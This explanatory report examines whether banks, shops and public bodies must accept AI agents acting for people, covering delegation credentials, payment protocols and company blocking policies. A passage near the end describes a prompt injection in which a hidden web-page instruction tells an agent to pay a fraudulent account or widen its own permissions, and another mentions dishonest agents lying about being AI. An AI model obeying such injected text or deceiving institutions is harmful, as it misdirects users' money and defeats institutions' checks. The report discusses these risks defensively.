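# Whether Institutions Must Accept AI Agents Acting for People

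## What it means for an institution to recognise an AI agent

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words and carries out the steps itself, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and paying. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observed in *Agentic AI and consumers* that most consumer AI still helped people decide what to do but left them to do it themselves. But by the end of September, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent, and OpenAI had launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat window, as the French site Developpez reports in *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*.

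Not every organisation welcomed AI agents. Amazon turned Muse away on 20 September, and JPMorgan Chase, the biggest US bank, confirmed in October that it blocks outside agents from operating customers' accounts. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, instead gave agents tools for its checkout. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* traces the difficulty to the fact that a user's permission for an agent to act does not mean the website has agreed to deal with it. Courts have rarely had to address this problem. When the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in August on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, it found almost no earlier case law on who is responsible for an agent's actions, McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

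### Agent, principal and institution

A delegated agent ("agent" for short) is an AI system that deals with an institution on the instructions of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. The institution is whoever receives the request, such as a shop, bank, court or benefits office.

*Agentic AI and consumers* defines an agent as a system that senses its surroundings, decides and acts. This excludes a bank's standing order, which moves money unsupervised but follows a fixed rule, and a simple chatbot, which writes an answer and then waits. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use a broader definition that covers any system based on a language model with some autonomy and access to tools, including ordinary chatbots that can search the web. The broader definition suits their subject, which is what happens to public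 offices once a competent legal letter costs almost nothing to write.

Institutions run their own agents, which can look much like a customer's. JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to where they earn more. It is still the bank's system, because the bank builds it, sets its limits and can change them. Software that sorts applications at a public office is the office's system for the same reason. The distinction depends on whose instructions the system follows, and a single company can both deal with outside agents and provide an agent for its customers. Amazon keeps outside agents out of its shop but also runs Buy for Me, which makes purchases for Amazon's customers on other brands' websites.

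The agent's supplier, such as Meta or Perplexity, is usually a further party. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model laws, therefore separates the consumer's contract with the supplier of the digital assistant from the contract the consumer makes with a business when buying with the assistant's help, as *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains. Suppliers also have their own interests, and the CMA worries about an agent that is not a "faithful servant" and steers its user towards products that pay someone else.

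"Agent" is also an old legal term for a person who can bind another, and the two senses are easy to confuse. The ELI's rules treat digital assistants as tools rather than as agents in the legal sense. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, doubted at the same webinar that this departs far from agency law, because the rules contain so many agent-like features. The Ninth Circuit also used the word "tool" when it interpreted the US anti-hacking statute. Calling the software a tool doesn't settle who is legally treated as having done what it does, which lawyers call the question of attribution.

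### A tenant with three errands

A hypothetical tenant whose heating has failed in November tells an agent to move money from a savings account to a current account at the bank, buy an electric heater from an online retailer, and object to the council's decision to refuse help with heating bills.

The harm from a mistake, and who bears it, depends on the errand. If the agent transfers money to the wrong account, the money may be hard to recover, and the tenant and the bank could end up disputing the loss. If it buys the wrong heater, the tenant can usually return it. A bad objection does the tenant little harm, but the council has to read and answer it. The CMA describes a similar service, an agent that manages shopping and household finances, and would have it ask for confirmation before any high-risk step. That safeguard protects the tenant but doesn't reduce the council's work.

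### Three levels of recognition

An institution recognises an AI agent when it treats the agent as a valid way for people to deal with the institution. At the lowest level, the institution tolerates the agent's access. At the next, the agent's acts have legal effect, so an order it places is valid. At the highest, the law requires the institution to accept the agent.

An institution can tolerate an agent's access to data without letting it move money, as JPMorgan does. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), agents can read some customer data, such as balances, when Plaid or a similar company that connects apps to bank accounts holds the user's credentials, but they cannot send money or pay bills. The tenant's agent could report that the savings account holds enough for a heater, but it could not send the money to buy one.

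The same bank also shows that the levels do not always build on one another. Chase, its retail arm, updated its digital services contract in October, and Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026) describes a clause that treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave that agent access. The customer is also responsible for the agent's misreadings and for anything it does beyond its authority, so legal effect can work against the principal. An agent that gets past the block could therefore bind the tenant even though the bank tried to keep it out. This is the bank's contractual position, and a court might decide a given case differently.

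The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a statute from 2000, is the clearest case of legal effect without a duty to accept. Under section 7001(h), nobody may deny a contract legal effect "solely because" one or more electronic agents took part in making it, so long as the agent's action "is legally attributable to the person to be bound". If the retailer takes the heater order, neither the retailer nor the tenant can escape the contract merely because software placed the order. But the retailer may refuse the order, because under section 7001(b)(2) the statute does not require any person to agree to use or accept electronic records or signatures. That exemption covers government agencies only for contracts to which they are a party. Even for other records, the statute concerns electronic form and does not oblige an agency to let an agent log in.

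Rules that require institutions to accept an agent are rarer, and the best working example does not involve AI. A browser can send websites an "opt-out preference signal", a line of machine-readable text indicating that the user does not want personal data sold or shared. Businesses that fall under California's privacy law and sell or share such data must treat the signal as a valid request and comply within 15 business days, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is OOPS And How Does A Business Respond?* They cannot make the user log in first. If the signal conflicts with a setting the user chose earlier on the site, businesses must follow the signal unless the user then says otherwise. Since January 2026 they have also had to show users that they have honoured it, for instance with a notice on the page, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026).

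California could impose such a strong duty partly because a mistaken signal does little harm. If the signal misstates what someone wants, a company stops selling data about a person who would not have minded. A misdirected bank transfer could do much more harm. The duty also covers only this signal, so the same rule does not require a shop to let an agent in the browser buy a heater.

A court does not recognise an agent at any level merely by refusing to treat its visit as hacking. The Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers when Perplexity's assistant shops there, and it lifted an order that had kept the assistant out. But Eric Goldman, in comments appended to McCarthy's article, points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity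 Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a federal judge cut back Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

### Five routes, and what the institution sees

An institution can apply a policy on agents only if it can tell when it is dealing with one, which depends heavily on how the request arrives.

An AI agent's work often reaches an institution as text that the AI wrote and a person sent. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for public services, across 11 jurisdictions, which officials or credible outsiders attributed to AI. In 87% of them, the AI contributed easily produced, legally fluent text, and in almost all cases people did the rest by hand. In the tenant's case, the agent would draft the objection, the tenant would paste it into the council's form, and the council would see a letter in the tenant's name. The council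 may suspect that AI was used if the letter is very long (some letters to German social courts ran past 4,000 pages) or cites a case that does not exist. AI use is harder to spot in the short boxes of a structured form, which lack these clues, so the 87% may partly reflect which uses of AI officials are able to notice.

On this route, the person is strictly speaking the one who acts, and institutions have the least ground to object. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom-of-information requests, takes this view in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Public authorities must answer a request written with AI if it meets the usual formal conditions, including a real name and an address for replies. Bots that send requests with no human involved are a separate concern, for which the ICO refers authorities to the same conditions.

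An agent can also operate the website itself through a browser. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, takes screenshots of the page on the user's screen and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon, so Amazon receives page requests from the customer's own computer, under the customer's login. Meta's Muse works from a dedicated virtual machine with its own copy of an ordinary browser, and Meta has said that its browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Websites can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists by name the software they want kept out, but Meta's documentation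 gives no name for Muse that Amazon could list.

Sites that want to know more must guess from behaviour, and they guess wrong in both directions. Walmart's checks that visitors are human unintentionally interrupted Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners.

An institution has to guess much less about who is connecting when it offers a programming interface, or API, which is a channel built for other software to use. Chase's older announcement *Plaid signs data agreement with JPMC* describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer authorises Plaid at the bank and a token then lets Plaid download the requested information without storing the customer's username and password. The bank knows which company is connecting and for which customer, and it chooses which operations to offer. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Charles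 Schwab, a US broker, is preparing connections through which outside agents could fetch balances and do research but not move money. Schwab sets that limit through its permissions, and the technical standard it uses does not require it. Shopify's tools go further and let an agent submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it.

The tenant faces an awkward trade-off. An API gives the institution the clearest view of the agent, but it exists only if the institution builds it, and the agent can use it only for what the institution allows. Through a browser, the agent can do nearly everything a customer can, because it looks like the customer to the institution.

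On the telephone, an institution can judge a caller only by their voice, their number and their answers. Synthetic speech lets an agent place the call, and banks may already be getting such calls. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* relays an Axios report that some agents had contacted bank call centres. A clerk who asks for a date of birth and a password learns only that the caller knows them, and the tenant's agent would know them too. The clerk can also ask whether the caller is an AI agent. Chase's terms, as Exame reports them, require automated tools to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when asked questions meant to distinguish them from people. An honest agent will comply, but the clerk needs to detect dishonest agents, which may lie.

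On the last route, the tenant's agent writes to the institution's own agent. Businesses already use AI agents to handle service requests and refunds, so a complaint about a broken heater might pass from one machine to another before any employee reads it. The retailer's system receives the complaint and, if the tenant has logged in, the account it came from. An ordinary chat window doesn't show whether a person typed the message. Two agents could in principle exchange more information, including who sent the message and with what authority, but only if both sides have agreed on a format for it.

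### The interests in conflict

The tenant wants to save time and to choose a helper freely. Comparing tariffs, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints is tiring, and *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that the burden is heaviest for households with the least time and confidence. The Ninth Circuit also gave some weight to choice itself, saying that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

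Banks say they refuse outside agents for security reasons. A JPMorgan spokeswoman told the broadcaster CNBC that the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials "because it is not safe", and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke of possibly thousands of rogue agents, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The danger is plausible, but the public evidence is thin so far. IBTimes UK points out that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Banks also have a commercial motive. Their shares came under pressure in September amid worry that agents would move customers' deposits to accounts that pay more interest, The Paypers reports. Because banks have both motives, an outsider will find it hard to tell which one led to a particular refusal.

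Public bodies worry more about workload. mySociety, a British organisation that aims to make it easier to deal with government, accepts in *New ICO guidance* (2026) that AI has made it easier to contact public authorities and has increased their burden. If the council responds to a flood of objections by charging a fee or requiring a visit in person, it adds friction for everyone, meaning the time, money or effort a person must spend to use a service. Schmitz and colleagues note that friction falls hardest on people who are poorer or less at ease with computers. The tenant's neighbour, who has no agent and wrote an objection by hand, may give up.

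## How an agent proves whom it acts for

When the tenant's agent asks the bank to move money, the bank may need to know four things: which software is making the request, who is responsible for that software, which person authorised it, and whether that authority covers this particular transfer. Knowing one does not establish the others. The bank could be sure that the software is Meta's Muse and still not know whether the tenant or a thief with the tenant's laptop gave it instructions. It could also know that the tenant authorised Muse but not whether that authority covered the savings account.

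The party that answers for an agent need not be the person using it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and that party to a number plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. It notes that an employer or an insurer might share responsibility for what an agent does. The law of attribution determines who must pay for an unauthorised act, even when the link shows whom to contact.

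In November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well governments' existing systems can establish whom an AI agent acts for and what it may do. She rated them strong at checking the identity of the person who approves an action, partly able to establish whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that a way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

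### What a shared password leaves out

The easiest way for the tenant to give an agent access to a bank account is to share the password. The bank then sees a correct login and assumes the tenant has logged in. The tenant may have told the agent to move no more than £300, but that instruction is in the agent's prompt, which the bank doesn't see. As far as the bank can tell, the agent may do anything the tenant may do, including emptying the savings account. The password also keeps working after the task is done, until the tenant changes it.

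In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor's agent that enters a patient portal with a basic login. The portal treats the agent as a fully capable doctor. The patient's file includes a video assessment, but the agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the login had specified the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a human to review.

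Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case from Indicio, which sells digital credentials. A traveller called Sarah gives a household AI assistant her airline login so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her air miles. The airline cannot tell whether her husband asked for a flight or someone hijacked the account.

Password managers solve only part of this. 1Password can fill in a login for Anthropic's Claude once the user approves, so the model never sees the password, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*. However, the website still receives an ordinary login, which doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. The World Bank advises giving agents their own short-lived credentials and never letting them use a citizen's login. But Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*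 reports that 46% of the more than 1,600 technical leaders surveyed by the software company Gravitee still used shared API keys, which work much like passwords for software.

### The tenant's transfer, step by step

A delegation credential is a verifiable record of who authorised an agent, to do what, within which limits and until when. South and colleagues build theirs on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that, for example, let a calendar app read a user's flight bookings from an airline.

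Suppose the tenant wants the agent to move up to £300 from savings to the current account by Friday night. The tenant logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then issues a delegation token, which is a small file with a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. The token refers to two other tokens, one identifying the tenant and one identifying the agent, which ties the permission to both.

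The token has to state its scope in terms a computer can check. A bank couldn't tell from "Move what I need for a heater" exactly what the tenant had authorised, and South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to enforce on its own. They would have a language model turn the tenant's sentence into structured rules for the tenant to review. Here the rules would name the two accounts, allow transfers in only one direction, cap the total at £300 and expire at midnight on Friday. Eichholtzer would also record whether the agent may pass its authority on, and whether one person can act alone, which matters if the savings account is joint.

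The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched for purchases by agents, shows how an agent can use a general permission to authorize a specific purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs an "open mandate" containing the limits and the agent's public key, ideally with the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase with its private key and presents both mandates. AP2's first version handles cards and similar payments, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists real-time bank transfers only as a future addition, but a bank could use the same method. The tenant's agent would present the £300 permission with its own signed order for £240. A thief who copied the permission could not use it without the agent's private key.

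The bank then checks the signatures, expiry date, accounts and amount, and whether the tenant has withdrawn the permission. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even where a company uses a language model to communicate with the agent. A message might cause a language model to approve an improper transfer, but it can't change the result of code that checks whether 240 is less than 300.

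The bank can keep the record of permission itself, query an outside register, or accept signed evidence that the agent carries. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is an outside register that online services can query in real time to check whether someone may act for another person. A record at the bank is probably the simplest to check, but the tenant would have to set up a new one at every institution.

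After the transfer, the bank sends back a signed receipt and keeps a log. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on users' rights to let agents into their accounts, proposes that the user also be able to see what the agent did, when, under which authorisation, and whether any step needed extra confirmation. The bank benefits from keeping its own log because one held only by the agent's supplier would be poor evidence in a dispute with that supplier.

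The tenant can revoke the permission at any time. The standard in *Delegation Rights* requires revocation to cancel the credential and stop any pending automated action. If the agent schedules a transfer on Tuesday for Thursday and the tenant revokes the permission on Wednesday, the transfer should not go through. The bank therefore has to check the permission again when it makes the transfer, because the copy it saved on Tuesday will still look valid.

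### A request above the cap

The heater turns out to cost more than the tenant expected, and the agent asks to move £340. The bank compares this with the £300 limit and refuses. The agent can't edit the limit, because the tenant's signature covers it. When a purchase doesn't clearly fit the mandate, a merchant using AP2 can send the error message "unresolved_constraint" to bring the user back to approve the exact transaction. The user approves it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model runs. The tenant's bank could likewise show the amount and the two accounts in its own app and let the tenant approve £340 this once.

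A cap is harder to enforce when an agent sends two £200 orders at the same moment. Each order is under the cap, but together they exceed it, so a bank that checks each one separately could let both through. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to reuse an open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but this helps only if the agent follows the rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol in which the system enforces the cap. Before an act goes ahead, the system sets aside part of the remaining allowance and issues a credential that works once. The first £200 order would leave £100, so the second would fail.

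### The main designs in late 2026

South and colleagues propose the most comprehensive method, which uses a delegation token. It would let a service that trusts the identity provider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the act. The token is a proposed addition to OAuth and OpenID Connect, which are already widely used.

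Chan and colleagues focus on the software and who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which Chan also co-wrote, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. An institution could then tell the tenant's session from millions of others that use the same model. The 2025 paper also proposes "identity binding", which would link the agent to a legal person, and certificates for claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. A certificate would be only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them.

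Signed web requests are further along but much narrower in scope. Under the draft internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. The draft does not cover authorisation, delegation or the user's identity. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog explainer from May 2026, OpenAI signs its Operator agent's requests this way, Google is experimenting with it, and the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel check the signatures.

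The payment network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses similar signatures, in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key, so a shop can tell from the signature that Visa has approved the software. The agent also sends data to help the shop recognise the customer and a signal that it intends to look at or buy a product. That signal comes from the agent, so it doesn't prove that the customer set a limit or that the purchase is within it. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers merchants and developers the specification and sample code. This shows that the protocol is available, but not how many shops use it.

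AP2 does address the limits, but the strength of its evidence depends on who signs. Either the user signs the mandate with a personal credential, or the agent's supplier signs it after getting the user's approval. In the second case, the shop has to trust the supplier's claim that the customer agreed. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and added support for purchases with no person present. But in July, Lumar (2026), which tracks how ready websites are for agents, rated AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified use in production by an outside company. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also aims to trace each purchase to the customer's explicit consent. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* reports controlled live transactions with banks across Europe.

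The EU's digital identity wallet could be used to prove such authority beyond shopping. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a wallet attestation that one party may spend up to €100 on behalf of another. Nobody may refuse an attestation merely because it is electronic, and some official attestations have the same legal effect as paper ones. Banks and telecoms companies will gradually have to accept the wallet where the law requires strong online identification. That duty is about identifying the customer and does not obviously oblige a bank to take orders from the customer's agent. In November 2026, the EU was still testing this way of proving authority.

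| Design | Which software | Who answers for it | Which person | Whether the act is allowed | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | The user, at least | Yes | Yes, if the limits are structured | Proposal that extends common login standards |
| Agent IDs and identity binding | Yes | Yes | If the user is the bound party | No | Proposal |
| Signed web requests | The holder of a published key | At most, the owner of a web domain | No | No | Draft standard, in some use |
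| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | A Visa-approved supplier | Partly | No | Open to merchants |
| AP2 | Yes | Partly | Yes, or on the supplier's word | Yes, for purchases | Early pilots |
| EU wallet attestation | If the attestation names it | Partly | Yes | Yes, within the stated limits | Testing and gradual rollout |

The designs that institutions already use carry the least information about the limits a user sets on an agent. One likely reason is that signing a web request involves only an operator and a website, whereas a spending cap requires the user, the agent and the institution to agree on what it means. Weak demand may be another reason. In a survey by the identity company Signicat, only 15% of European consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*.

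### What a valid credential cannot settle

A stolen credential still passes the checks, so an institution cannot tell an agent from someone who has stolen its API key. Tying the permission to the agent's private key stops a thief who copies only the permission, but not one who breaks into the system that holds both. Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to revoke a signing key. The operator can delete the key from the published list, but websites go on accepting it until they refresh their saved copies. Someone who captures a request can also replay it to the same site until its signature expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The early expiry and small cap on the tenant's permission would limit the loss in such cases but not prevent it.

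Agents may also pass work to other agents. The tenant's agent might ask a specialist budgeting agent to work out how much the tenant can spare. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) requires each grant in such a chain to be no wider than the one before:

$$scope(DG_{i+1}) \subseteq scope(DG_i)$$

Here $DG_i$ is one delegation grant and $DG_{i+1}$ is the next. The tenant's agent could let the budgeting agent make transfers of up to £100, or none, but not £500. It could let the budgeting agent read balances only if the tenant had included that permission in the original grant.

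The rule stops authority from growing, but it does not show that the tenant wanted a second agent involved. The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would bar an agent from passing authority to another company's system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. Withdrawing permission also becomes more complicated, because two people may have authorised the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that cuts a single link in a chain of permission and leaves the agent with access as long as another valid chain reaches it.

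Credentials protect least against the misuse of an authorised agent that has been misled. Suppose a web page about heaters contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to send a deposit to a certain account, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's identity is genuine, the tenant has authorised it, and it signs the order with its own key. The bank would still refuse, because the permission covers only transfers between the tenant's own accounts. But buying the heater requires a looser permission, perhaps up to £300 at any shop, which would also allow a payment to a fraudulent shop. Narrow limits protect the tenant well when the tenant knows in advance where the money should go, but much less when the agent has to find the seller.

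Hidden text could also lead the agent to draft wider permission rules than the tenant asked for. AP2's trusted surface gives the tenant a chance to notice this. But South and colleagues warn that people who get frequent requests start to approve them without reading, so institutions would do better to require confirmation only for unusual or risky acts.

### A duty to disclose that an agent is acting

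All of this assumes that the agent identifies itself, which an agent in an ordinary browser does not have to do. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) proposes a duty to disclose the use of a digital assistant. The disclosure would normally be built into the software, so the tenant would not have to remember to make it. The duty would bind businesses as well as consumers, so the retailer would have to disclose its own agent too.

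The institute's no-barrier principle depends on this disclosure duty. Under the principle, traders could not prohibit digital assistants in a general, arbitrary or unjustified way, though it allows defined exceptions, for instance to prevent manipulation. A trader can hardly apply an exception to assistants it can't detect. Disclosure could also let agents into sites that would otherwise shut out all automation. South and colleagues suggest that sites meant for humans could admit agents with a proven link to a real person.

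But disclosure also makes agents easier to block. Meunier and Major note that a website can block a signed identifier just as it blocks an internet address today. A signature would have given Amazon the identifier for Muse that Meta did not publish. Where institutions are free to refuse every agent, as some banks do, a disclosure duty mostly penalises suppliers that obey it, while disguised agents still get through. This is a good argument against imposing the duty on its own, but a much weaker one against the institute's full proposal, under which a trader that learns of an agent would also need a reason to turn it away. Institutions could reward disclosure without any new law, for example by offering faster service or higher request limits through the separate channels for agents that Chan and colleagues discuss.

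A website can learn that software is acting without learning whom it acts for, and the worry about anonymity is partly about the second fact. Meunier and Major accept that their signatures make agents less anonymous. They advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. Where someone must be traceable, Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. They also warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

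South and colleagues point out that an identity provider that handles every login can build a profile of what a person's agents do across many services. Credentials that reveal only the necessary claim reduce this risk, because a shop could learn that the agent may spend £80 without learning the tenant's name or full limit.

A sensible duty could therefore require software to disclose that it is an agent wherever it acts, but to name its user only where a human doing the same thing would have to give a name. The bank already knows who the tenant is, so the tenant loses no anonymity by being named there. A shopper who compares heater prices in person does not give a name at every shop, and an agent comparing them for the shopper should not have to give one either.

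## How private organisations admit, restrict or block agents

An agent that identifies itself can still fail to buy the heater. The retailer's terms may forbid the purchase, or a setting at its security supplier may block the agent even when the retailer wants to sell to the tenant.

### Where the heater purchase can fail

A site's terms of use can prohibit agents from making purchases for people. eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me" agents that lack eBay's permission, Engadget reports. Shoppers who sent Meta's Muse agent to Amazon in September got a pop-up saying "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The message added that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026). Amazon can therefore object to a customer's use of Muse whether or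 not Meta agreed to the conditions.

The retailer's robots.txt file may also name the agent. In 2025, Amazon used its file to disallow software from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google by name, then added six more AI crawlers, including Meta's, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. Obeying the file is voluntary, but a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare that stands between a site and its visitors, can refuse traffic outright (Liu et al., 2025).

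Bot detection estimates whether a visit is automated, but an agent buying one heater for a tenant can look much like a program testing stolen passwords. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, told The Verge that agents trigger defences built against scams and hacking, Infobae reports. The retailer may not notice that it is blocking the agent. A site's firewall can block an agent that its robots.txt allows, according to squirrelscan's *Blocking AI agents at the edge*, a guide for site owners. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI.

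A site that is suspicious of a visitor may then ask them to prove that they are human. An agent that respects the test has to hand the browser back to the tenant, who may be at work. Shopify's checkout tools allow for this by returning control to the shopper whenever a step requires the shopper's own authentication.

Some companies go further and reserve the right to block the customer. Booking.com warns that it may block the accounts of users it suspects of using unauthorised voice assistants, according to a survey of company terms by Inc. Russia. The restaurant booking service Resy may block users who break its rules on agents.

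Finally, the payment has to go through. Muse pays with a card number generated for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Shopify's Shop Pay never shares the buyer's card with the agent, according to techAU's *Shopify Digital Stores are now ready for customers’ agents to go shopping*. Both methods limit what a misled agent can leak, but the card issuer may still decline an order it finds unusual. In November, Visa (2026) opened its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment companies that want to test orders placed by agents. More than 175 card issuers were already taking part. J.P. Morgan Payments joined, although the group it belongs to keeps agents out of its customers' accounts.

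### What the companies allow

Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. An Amazon spokeswoman, Lara Hendrickson, said that outside shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. Amazon complains that Meta never said Muse would enter the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that credentials go into secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them, which answers only part of the complaint about credentials and does not address the complaint about identification. Volny.cz reports that Amazon had required agents to identify themselves since 4 March, under rules published on its seller forum.

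The banks acted within about a week of one another in October. Citigroup and Charles Schwab, like JPMorgan Chase, refuse to let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, according to *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, a comparison of the banks' policies by the law firm Hunton. Wells Fargo's terms, by contrast, have let customers use agents "at your own risk" since 24 November. The bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, accepts no duty to monitor agents, and may cut one off at any time.

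| Policy | Company | What an outside agent may do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Shopify | Search, fill a basket and order once the buyer confirms | techAU, Engadget |
| Open access at the customer's risk | Wells Fargo | Act in the account until the bank objects | Hunton |
| Approved agents only | Target | Log in, order and start returns, if the agent is on Target's list | Inc. Russia |
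| Approved agents only | Resy | Use the service through ChatGPT or Claude | Inc. Russia |
| Prior permission | eBay, Booking.com | Nothing automated without the company's consent | Inc. Russia |
| Paid licence | Yelp | Use data, and take some actions through approved integrations | Inc. Russia |
| Human confirmation | Bank of America | Make no outgoing payment without a person's approval | Volny.cz |
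| Ban on acting, with some reading | JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Schwab | Read limited data through approved connections, which Schwab is still building | Hunton |
| Ban on booking | Delta | No booking; Delta offers no integration for it | Volny.cz |
| Ban on unauthorised agents | United | No searching, booking or managing trips | Inc. Russia |
| Case by case | Amazon | Whatever Amazon permits; it blocks Muse | Inc. Russia, Constantin |

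Very few of these companies refuse AI altogether. Target approves its own assistant and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but may change this list at any time. Yelp lets ChatGPT users book restaurant tables through its licensing.

Shopify's policy has also changed considerably. In July 2025 it added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files that barred agents from completing a payment without a final review step, as Digiday's *Shopify has quietly set boundaries for ‘buy-for-me’ AI bots on merchant sites* reports. By December its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, was promising to make every Shopify store "agent-ready by default", according to BetaKit's *Shopify merchants can now sell products through AI chatbots*. The company opened its checkout to agents but kept the buyer's confirmation. That seems about right for a heater, because one tap from the tenant prevents most wrong orders and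 is almost no burden on the shop.

### Accidental blocks and Cloudflare's defaults

Some companies block agents by accident. Walmart's checks interrupted Muse unintentionally, and the property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences against data scraping sometimes catch agents it otherwise permits, Engadget reports. In other cases, it is unclear whether the company meant to block agents. Users told The Verge that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, but a user cannot tell from a failed page whether the company changed its policy or its firewall. Delta says it acts against unauthorised automation but has not confirmed whether it blocks particular agents.

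Many sites now block agents through a default setting that the site's owner may never have looked at. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, which in July 2026 began sorting AI traffic into three kinds that any customer can allow or block. "Search" covers software that indexes pages, "Training" covers software that collects text to train models, and "Agent" covers software acting for a person, usually in real time. Since 15 September, the default for new domains has been to allow Search and to block Training and Agent on pages that display advertisements. Free accounts moved to the same settings unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

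In Cloudflare's announcement, *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement signals that the owner meant a person to see the page. If a rule blocked agents from pages with advertisements, a tenant's agent shopping for a heater could still use a shop that carries none. It could not read a magazine that reviews heaters and depends on advertising, so it would find it easier to buy a heater than to learn which ones are good.

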